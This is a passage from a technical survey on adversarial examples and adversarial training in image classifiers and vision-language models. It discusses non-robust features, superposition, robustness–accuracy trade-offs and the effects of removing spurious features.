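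He also built a dataset with no plausible non-robust features, where a network must tell black squares from white ones. With some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong, a network that had memorised the training set changed its answer on almost every test image when each pixel was changed by 0.01. A simple rule for the same task can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results but replied that fixing such bugs would not remove the adversarial examples that come from predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs".

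Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. He argues that for any robust feature, someone can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data, so every dataset has non-robust features and their presence is not informative about the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related case, in which the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but point out that an attack on such a feature would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the shifted labels would then do badly on ordinary images. The experiment is better evidence than the definition that useful non-robust features are real.

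### Do the patterns help with other tasks?

Li and colleagues argue for a stricter test, in which a real feature should help a network learn about images without labels as well as with them. They made training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary supervised learning. The other three used no labels and trained networks to recognise altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify an image's class from what each network had learned, as a fraction of the score for a network trained on the original images.

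For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between the four kinds of training, even with the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

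This is good evidence that the patterns carry little information about what an image depicts, but weaker evidence that they are absent from the data. Training a network to fill in hidden patches does little to make it represent a very faint pattern, however well the pattern predicts the label. On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features still gave 64.5% of normal accuracy under supervised learning, so training on labels favors using them.

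### Too many features in too little space

A rival account puts the cause in how networks store information. Researchers often describe a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can pack in many more if it lets them overlap. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are inactive on any given input. The drawback is interference. If a layer's activity is the sum of features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, then the network's reading of feature j is

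aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i,

where vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by just 0.05 raises the reading of j by 0.5, although j itself has not changed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Adversarially trained versions appeared to have less of it, and images altered by one type of attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as unaltered images did. They could not vary superposition directly in a real network,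 so the evidence that it causes vulnerability there is incomplete.

Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a new network can learn something useful from the mislabelled images because the alterations activate overlapping combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves. If that is right, the photographs need not contain any separate invisible pattern.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that how similarly networks pack their features, and so whether attacks transfer between them, depends on the data. When the features in their toy data were independent, attacks transferred 5% of the time. When correlations linked all the features, different networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98% of the time. When there were enough dimensions for every class to have its own,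 none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

Stevinson and colleagues' results for image classifiers are more mixed. They used the overlap between classes in the final layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and present their account as a complement to the one based on non-robust features.

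The two accounts can also be parts of one explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 faint features, so they had fewer features to represent. The split was this clean partly because the strong features were 30 times larger than the faint ones and the networks only had to reproduce their inputs, not classify anything.

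### What each account implies about cost

If an invisible pattern is an artefact of the model, removing it loses little knowledge. In Nakkiran's black and white squares, stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier and lost only the memorised noise. If the pattern is in the data, removing it discards real information about the label, which neither a larger network nor better training can replace. In the example with two measurements, accuracy drops from 98.7% to 84% when the learner may use only the strong one.

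A network that has to keep its features apart can also represent fewer of them, because it can't use superposition. Gorton and Lewis note that packing features together in this way lets a network behave like a much larger one. A bigger network might make up for the lost capacity, but it would need more computing power.

The shifted-label experiment is hard to explain if all the patterns are artefacts, so designers who exclude them will probably lose some real information, and more in some fields than others. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds such patterns throughout medical imaging, where a faint one could be a sign of disease.

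## Adversarial training and which hypotheses it removes

A rule that relies on a faint pattern can fail when an input is changed slightly. Adversarial training removes such rules by making these changes to the training inputs while keeping the original labels. For example, an altered photograph of a deer might combine the shape of a deer with the faint pattern of a cat. Labeled "deer", this photograph is a distinguishing input because it fits a rule based on shape but not one based on the faint pattern.

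### The algorithm

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Let θ stand for the model's internal numbers, x for an input, y for its label and L for the loss, a measure of the model's error. The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted alterations δ. The inner maximum picks the most damaging alteration for each example, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce the resulting loss, averaged over the data. If the loss is low even for the most damaging alteration, no permitted alteration can fool the model on those examples.

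Human judgement comes in through the choice of S. Training keeps the label y after an alteration, on the assumption that people would give the altered input the same label, so Mądry and colleagues chose S to approximate what looks similar to a person. They mostly used an L-infinity limit, which lets every pixel change by up to ε. The other common choice is an L2 limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

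For a large network, nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, the usual way of making adversarial examples. With an L-infinity limit, the training procedure is as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each pixel by a random amount within the limit.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
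3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times.
4. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and go on to the next batch.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a CIFAR-10 network trained against a seven-step attack. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, each step had size 2, and the total change to any pixel value was limited to ε = 8. The network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack.

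The method only works if the attack comes close to the true maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different alterations, but the losses were all very similar. This suggests that attacks of this kind rarely miss a much worse alteration, although it can't rule out a few isolated ones. With the larger limits, networks trained against a weaker attack that took a single big step learned to resist only that step and had no protection against the full procedure. Network size also mattered, and some small networks assigned every image to the same class.

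### Balancing the two kinds of error

This objective uses only altered inputs, so it gives designers no direct way to choose how much ordinary accuracy to trade for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted alteration would change the answer. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

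min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f is the model and x′ is any permitted alteration of x. The first term compares the model's output with the label. The second compares its outputs on x and x′, which requires no label, so unlabelled data can help with this term.

The training loop is mostly the same as before, except that the attack now searches for the alteration that changes the model's output the most. The search has to start from x plus a little random noise, because at x itself the original and altered inputs give identical outputs and the gradient is zero.

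The weight 1/λ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and ordinary accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. At a low weight, training can still select a brittle rule if the rule is accurate enough.

### Gradients that people find meaningful

Adversarial training also changes what people see when they inspect a model. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2018 paper, compared the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise to a person, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the image.

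The same difference appears when someone repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a network's score for some class. With a standard network, the result is usually a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained one, it starts to look like the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that this also happens with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse and found that training classifiers directly to have gradients that make sense to people made them more robust. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the link to off-manifold robustness, meaning insensitivity to changes that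 take an image outside the range of natural images.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps on a scale from 1 to 5. For giving enough information to understand the decision, maps from standard networks averaged 2.08 and maps from adversarially trained networks averaged 2.99. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02 and 3.08. Participants often described the maps from adversarially trained networks as "sharper but incomplete", though.

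These ratings show only that people prefer the maps. Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps' accuracy separately by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring how much the network's performance dropped. Adversarial training raised the score on this test from 0.20 to 0.23 for CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 for a set of clothing pictures. The maps also became less stable in one respect, since they could change noticeably when the network's output hardly changed.

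Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical explanation for the cleaner maps. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and the attack limit shrinks towards zero, training settles on a classifier that has the best achievable accuracy and, among those, minimises

average size of the input gradient + α · complexity

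where complexity measures how large the network's weights have to be and α is a constant. How to measure the gradient's size depends on the attack. For an L-infinity limit, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and a penalty on that sum tends to push many entries to zero. The theorem covers networks with two layers and a variant of adversarial training similar to TRADES. In experiments with larger image classifiers, Lunk and colleagues also found smaller gradients with more entries near zero.

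This result describes fairly directly what adversarial training does to the consistent set. Among equally accurate rules, the training favours those whose output changes least when the pixels change, whether or not people would endorse the features behind them. An adversarially trained network that relied on snow to recognise wolves could have a gradient map that clearly showed the snow. The map would help people notice the problem, but the training would not have removed it.

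### Fewer features inside the model

Elimadi's toy study of August 2026 shows the same selection inside a network. Of 100 features, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint ones. It dropped 70 at each of the four levels of sparsity he tried (sparsity is how often features are inactive). At the two highest levels, an ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features, so it had enough room for the faint ones. Elimadi's explanation is that an attack can easily overwrite a faint feature, and every overwritten feature adds to the loss, so the loss is lower if the network doesn't represent that feature.

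In another version of the experiment, all 100 features were equally strong, but the network still dropped more of them under adversarial training than under ordinary training. It generally dropped the features that interfered most with others. Adversarial training can therefore remove a feature because of how the network stores it, even if the feature is as strong as the rest.

A follow-up the next month, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), tested a real language model, GPT-2 Small, which is old and has 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained copies of it further on the same billion tokens of text. One copy trained normally, and the others trained under a ten-step attack. Since text has no pixels to adjust, the attack altered the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Elimadi then compared how the normal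 copy and the most robust one complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to". Both got more than 99% of these right.

He first split each model's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents the activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The robust model had 1,196 features active at the relevant words, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. He then looked for each model's circuit, the set of internal connections that reproduces its behaviour on the task. Out of 32,491 connections, the models needed roughly these numbers:

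| Share of the behaviour reproduced | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had fewer active features, but its circuit was smaller only when Elimadi required a nearly complete account of the behaviour. The size advantage at 90% and 95% held for all four robust models that passed his checks, and for another pair of models trained on different text. The evidence comes from one small model and one well-matched task. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model's score fell from 0.671 to 0.442, so any simplification there could just mean the model was worse at the task.

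A smaller circuit should make it easier to check which rule a model has learned, but it is not evidence that the rule is the right one.

### Correct rules that are brittle

Adversarial training penalises brittle rules, even when they are correct. Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between "negative" and "positive" in stripes of width ε. A rule that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can move any input by ε can push it into a neighbouring stripe, so the rule is always wrong under attack. A rule that labels every input "positive" is wrong only half the time, with or without an attack. If the weight on robustness is high enough, training with TRADES produces the rule that ignores the input.

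A less artificial case might be a hairline fracture that appears on an X-ray as a thin, faint line. Radiologists would endorse the line as the reason for the diagnosis. But if an attacker could erase it within the permitted limit, adversarial training would discourage the model from using it, by training it on images that no longer show a fracture but are still labeled "fracture". A smaller limit would let the model keep using the line, but also more of the patterns that people can't see.

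In the four-feature example, adversarial training amounts to forbidding C, which leaves "follow B" in the consistent set. If A, the intended feature, is as faint as C, the method forbids both, and only "follow B" remains.

### Why spurious features can help against an attacker

Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, prove this for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They assume that the data follow a normal distribution and that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. The average squared error under attack is then

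c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ is the typical size of the model's error without an attack, ε is the attack limit, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. ‖θ‖ is the size of the model's weights, and how to measure it depends on the type of attack. Against an L2 attacker, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Against an L-infinity attacker, it is the sum of their absolute values. Since a linear model's input gradient is just its list of weights, this is the same measure of size that appears in Lunk and colleagues' theorem.

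Suppose the training data contain a core feature and an identical spurious copy. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each. Both options give the same predictions in training, so ordinary training doesn't favor either. But an L2 attacker has to divide its budget between the two features if the model uses both. Splitting the weight reduces the weight norm ‖θ‖ from 1 to √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, so the attack does less harm.

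An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so splitting the weight between the copies does not reduce ‖θ‖ (½ + ½ is still 1). But ‖θ‖ can fall if the spurious copy has a larger scale. For example, if its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on that copy alone gives the same predictions and reduces ‖θ‖ to ⅓. The table shows the error under attack when σ and ε are both 0.1.

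| Where the weight goes | Attacker | Size of the weights | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | Either | 1 | 0.036 |
| Half on each | L2 | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Half on each | L-infinity | 1 | 0.036 |
| Copy at three times the scale only | L-infinity | 0.33 | 0.016 |

Without an attack, all of these models have a training error of 0.01. Suppose the core feature has a variance of 1 and the copy becomes unrelated to it after training. The error of the half-and-half model then rises to 0.51. The error of the model that uses only the large copy rises to 2.01, which is worse than the 1.01 from always predicting zero.

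Moayeri and colleagues looked for the same effect in twenty networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. All were ResNets, then a standard design for image classifiers. Ten had been trained against L2 attacks and ten against L-infinity attacks. One test used images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class of image or from a random class. When the backgrounds came from a random class instead of the same class, the accuracy of the ResNet50 trained against the strongest L2 attack fell by 18.9% of its value, compared with 9.7% for a standard ResNet50. Measured in percentage points, the drop was larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten L2 networks, but for only five of the ten L-infinity networks.

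On Waterbirds, all the L2 networks and 60% of the L-infinity networks lost more accuracy than standard ones when the background did not match the bird. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, which complicates such comparisons, so Moayeri and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with its accuracy on two harder sets of images. On blurred or noisy images, which keep their usual backgrounds, adversarially trained networks retained about the same share of their accuracy as standard ones. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, they retained a smaller share than standard ones.

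A further experiment showed why a spurious feature can help a network withstand attacks. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures in five of the classes were slightly red and most in the other five were slightly green, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same tints. Small alterations cannot easily reverse a visible tint, so the tint is a good feature by the standard of robustness to attack.

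### When the effect reverses

The mixed results for L-infinity training did not show when it helps and when it hurts. Wang, Pan and Wang (*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, 2026) studied this question with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature matched the label and how separable each feature was, meaning the distance between its values for the two classes relative to the noise. To simplify the mathematics, they trained one linear classifier on clean data, used it to alter the data once, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They compared the two classifiers on test data where the spurious feature was no longer informative.

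When the spurious feature matched the label only moderately often, L-infinity alterations made the second classifier more accurate than the first across a wide range of separabilities. When the spurious feature nearly always matched the label, these alterations helped if the core feature was more separable, but could do harm if the spurious feature was. L2 alterations did not consistently help.

The results for strong correlations fit Moayeri and colleagues' point about scale. Wang and colleagues gave both features the same amount of noise, so the more separable feature was the one with the larger scale. An L-infinity attacker shifts both features by the same amount, which is a smaller fraction of the larger one. Adversarial training then favours the larger feature, whether or not it is the core one.

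Wang and colleagues got similar results when they altered the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does. But they used only artificial, two-dimensional data, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real images. A designer would therefore struggle to predict whether adversarial training would increase or reduce a real network's reliance on backgrounds.

### The coin and the wall

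In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall are both plainly visible. An attacker who can make only small changes to the pixels can't move the coin away from the wall, so none of the altered frames distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the wall". Adversarial training would probably leave both goals in the consistent set.

Adversarial training might even favour the wrong goal. Suppose the wall covers 16 times as many pixels as the coin and stands out equally well from the background. A linear wall detector can spread its weight over all those pixels, so an L2 attacker needs a perturbation four times as large to fool it as to fool a coin detector. An L-infinity attacker needs one of the same size for both. The goal "go right" is more robust still. An agent with that goal has to watch for obstacles, but it doesn't need to see the coin or the wall, so changing either wouldn't divert it. Deep networks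 may not behave like linear models, but this argument gives no reason to expect adversarial training to favour the coin.

The permitted alterations would have to include moving the coin, and the reward with it, to separate the goals. Designers who can specify that alteration already know that the coin is what matters, so they could instead place it at random in a few percent of the training levels.

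## What accuracy is lost when predictive features are dropped

A learner that is allowed to use a feature can still use any rule that ignores it, so forbidding the feature can't raise the best accuracy the learner could reach on data like its training data. Forbidding it will lower that accuracy unless the remaining features carry the same information, as A did in the four-feature example.

Restricting a model to human-endorsed features may make it less accurate on new examples drawn the same way as the training examples, and training may take more computation. The model may also lose features that would have kept predicting the answer when conditions changed. Lower accuracy in familiar conditions doesn't always mean the model has lost such features. For example, an X-ray model that ignores chest drains loses only information about treatment, but if it ignores faint hairline fractures, it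 loses evidence of the injury itself.

### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* describes an artificial task that no classifier can perform both very accurately and robustly. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean of η times the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and η is 0.03.

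A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves the mean to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. This shift is far too small to flip the strong feature.

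The paper proves that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 2η or more is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

where p is how often the strong feature matches the label. With p at 95%, the limit is 19δ.

This is because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Without an attack, the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones in the 5% of inputs where the strong feature is wrong, so a classifier should follow the weak features. Under attack, the two conflict in the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. Both kinds of conflict look the same to the classifier, so it has to follow the same features in both.

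| Share of conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong feature | Highest possible ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

For each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that the classifier gives up, its accuracy under attack can rise by 19 points. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution.

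People recognise objects both accurately and robustly, so the two goals may not conflict in real photographs. But the paper notes that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. It also reports that linear classifiers for handwritten digits became more accurate but less robust when they could use more of the weakly predictive pixels, though this is only modest evidence about photographs.

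Adversarial training can also improve ordinary accuracy when data are scarce. With small training sets of digits, it helped networks generalise, presumably by keeping them from fitting noise. The benefit shrank as the training sets grew and eventually became a loss.

### The loss on standard image tests

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the ordinary accuracy of adversarially trained models and their accuracy under AutoAttack, but not what an ordinarily trained model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 models on the leaderboard. The table gives the average loss in accuracy relative to an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar design, along with the leaderboard's records.

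| Test and attack limit | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Record accuracy under attack | Record holder's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 3.5 points | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 7.6 points | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity limit of 4/255 | 8.5 points | 62.12% | 78.80% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 17.5 points | 44.78% | 75.13% |

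Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points or less. The comparison is rough because Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources and, for about half the robust models, used an ordinary model of a related design rather than the same one. Among pairs with the same design, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes instead of ten, so its larger loss may mean that finer distinctions depend more on faint features.

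Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) found in *MeanSparse* that non-robust features survive adversarial training in a weakened form. To block these features, they took networks that others had adversarially trained and replaced any internal value close to its average with that average. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under attack from 59.56% to 62.12% and left ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged. The small variations they removed apparently contributed little to ordinary accuracy, though an attacker could exploit them.

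The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, but the leaderboard omits a better ImageNet result from the same year. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much larger networks on a web-scale collection of images and beat the earlier L-infinity record by 11.4 points. The largest network they released gets 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet images right and 71.0% under attack. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison scores 91.0% and the median one 82.6%, so a robust model can now be more accurate than a typical ordinary one if its developers have enough data and computation.

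### Medical images

Discarding faint patterns could reduce accuracy more on medical scans than on photographs of animals. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* measured this loss on five tasks, using images that included tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound scans. The researchers first repeated Ilyas and colleagues' random-label experiment, altering each pixel by at most 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate.

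The networks trained on the altered images did better than chance on all five tasks. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing would score 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage of robust features that Goh found in this experiment.

The researchers then trained networks with TRADES, which should make them rely mostly on robust features. They compared these with ordinarily trained networks on clean images and on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. The paper highlights PathMNIST and OctMNIST, the second of which contains retinal scans.

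| Task and training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points, but on most tasks it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where adversarial training did not give the best results on corrupted images and even the network trained on non-robust features alone did well on them. A feature that an attacker can easily reverse may therefore remain predictive when images are blurred or noisy.

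Which network is better depends on how often images are corrupted. The figures in the table imply that adversarial training raises overall accuracy on PathMNIST if more than about 37% of the images a model receives are corrupted, and on OctMNIST if more than about 24% are. These thresholds apply only to corruptions like those tested. The researchers did not try images from other hospitals, and they did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have closed much of the gap with less loss of accuracy. They also shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which would erase many of the fine details that a radiologist uses.

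### The price in computation, and a ceiling

Adversarial training is expensive because every training step includes an attack. The medical study put the cost at about ten times that of ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how much robustness more computation can buy. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on up to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas of this kind to the results:

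loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, also depends on the quality of the synthetic images.

Bartoldson and colleagues used these formulas to choose the size of their network and dataset. The resulting network reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on ordinary images. Amini and colleagues later modified a network of this design to set the current CIFAR-10 record. The formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will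 have to come from better methods, since scaling up is impractical.

To find out why there was a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, the three averaged 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. Three raters from the research team are a small sample and not very independent, but the formulas gave a similar figure without using human judgements.

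At the usual CIFAR-10 limit on image changes, people would not always give an altered image its original label, although adversarial training assumes they would. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create such images. A network trained to call an image "horse" when it now looks like something else learns to ignore visible evidence, so some of the lost accuracy may come from losing real knowledge.

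### Narrowing the cost for vision-language models

Vision-language models relate images to text. CLIP, a widely used one, learned from over 400 million captioned images from the web. It can classify images in a new dataset without further training by matching each image to the closest of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog". Developers usually make it robust with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the finished model on adversarial examples, often made from ImageNet images.

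Adversarial fine-tuning can erase much of what CLIP learned in pretraining. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard version lowered CLIP's average accuracy on 14 other datasets from 62.0% to 51.4%. Another version raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 59.8% to 61.7%, so testing only on ImageNet would have missed its drop from 33.3% to 21.5% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

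Xing and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by fine-tuning on captioned web images, as in CLIP's original training, and penalising changes to how the model represents images. Average ordinary accuracy was 55.8%. Accuracy under attacks with a limit of 1/255 was 37.7%, compared with 32.2% for the standard method. With a limit of 4/255, it was only about 4%.

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller loss of accuracy. They replaced parts of ordinary CLIP, one after another, with the corresponding parts of a version fine-tuned for robustness. On one dataset, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the next component raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the rest added little. On a dataset outside the fine-tuning data, replacing the deeper layers gradually lowered accuracy both with and without an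 attack.

Nie and colleagues therefore did not change CLIP's weights. They added a filter that removes the finest detail from each image, and mixed a fixed pattern into the output of an early component to make it less sensitive to the input. Learning the pattern took 2,000 images, while the usual fine-tuning takes 1.28 million. The table shows averages over 16 datasets, with a limit of 4/255 for both attacks.

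| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under APGD-CE | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Usual adversarial fine-tuning | 56.2% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 67.0% | 57.2% | 53.5% |

APGD-CE is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and PGD is projected gradient descent. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so the new method's accuracy under attack is at most 53.5%, about the same as with the usual fine-tuning. The improvement is in ordinary accuracy, where the average loss falls from 13.6 points to 2.8. Some tasks lost more than the average. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% on photographs of food and from 54.8% to 45.6% on satellite images, perhaps because these tasks depend more on fine texture.

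### Losing accuracy by removing a redundant feature

So far, most of the lost accuracy has come from dropping features that carry information of their own. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer and the spurious feature adds no information.

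In one of their examples, the correct answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where the three z's are core features, and the spurious feature s equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The learner is trained on one data point, where z₁ is 1, z₂ and z₃ are 0, s is 1 and the answer is 2. Many linear rules fit this point, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without s, it puts a weight of 2 on z₁. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, so it predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

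| New input | Correct answer | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only z₂ is 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only z₃ is 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃. Using s happens to give the right weight for z₂ and a badly wrong one for z₃, so removing s lowers accuracy on groups of people or images that vary mainly in z₂ and raises it on those that vary mainly in z₃. Enough varied training examples would make both models exact, whereas in the task with 10,000 weak features, accuracy is lost however much data there is.

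Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower the error even in balanced data, where the feature is unrelated to the answer in both the training and test sets. They also trained neural networks to detect toxic comments, with words for social identities as the spurious features, and to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the spurious features lowered average accuracy, but the change for individual groups ranged from a 30% increase to a 7% decrease.

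Their remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data. A model with access to the spurious feature labels this data, and a second model learns from those labels without access to the feature. The second model was about as accurate on average as the first, and changing the spurious feature no longer affected it. But it can also learn the first model's mistakes. In the example above, it would learn the same wrong weight for z₃.

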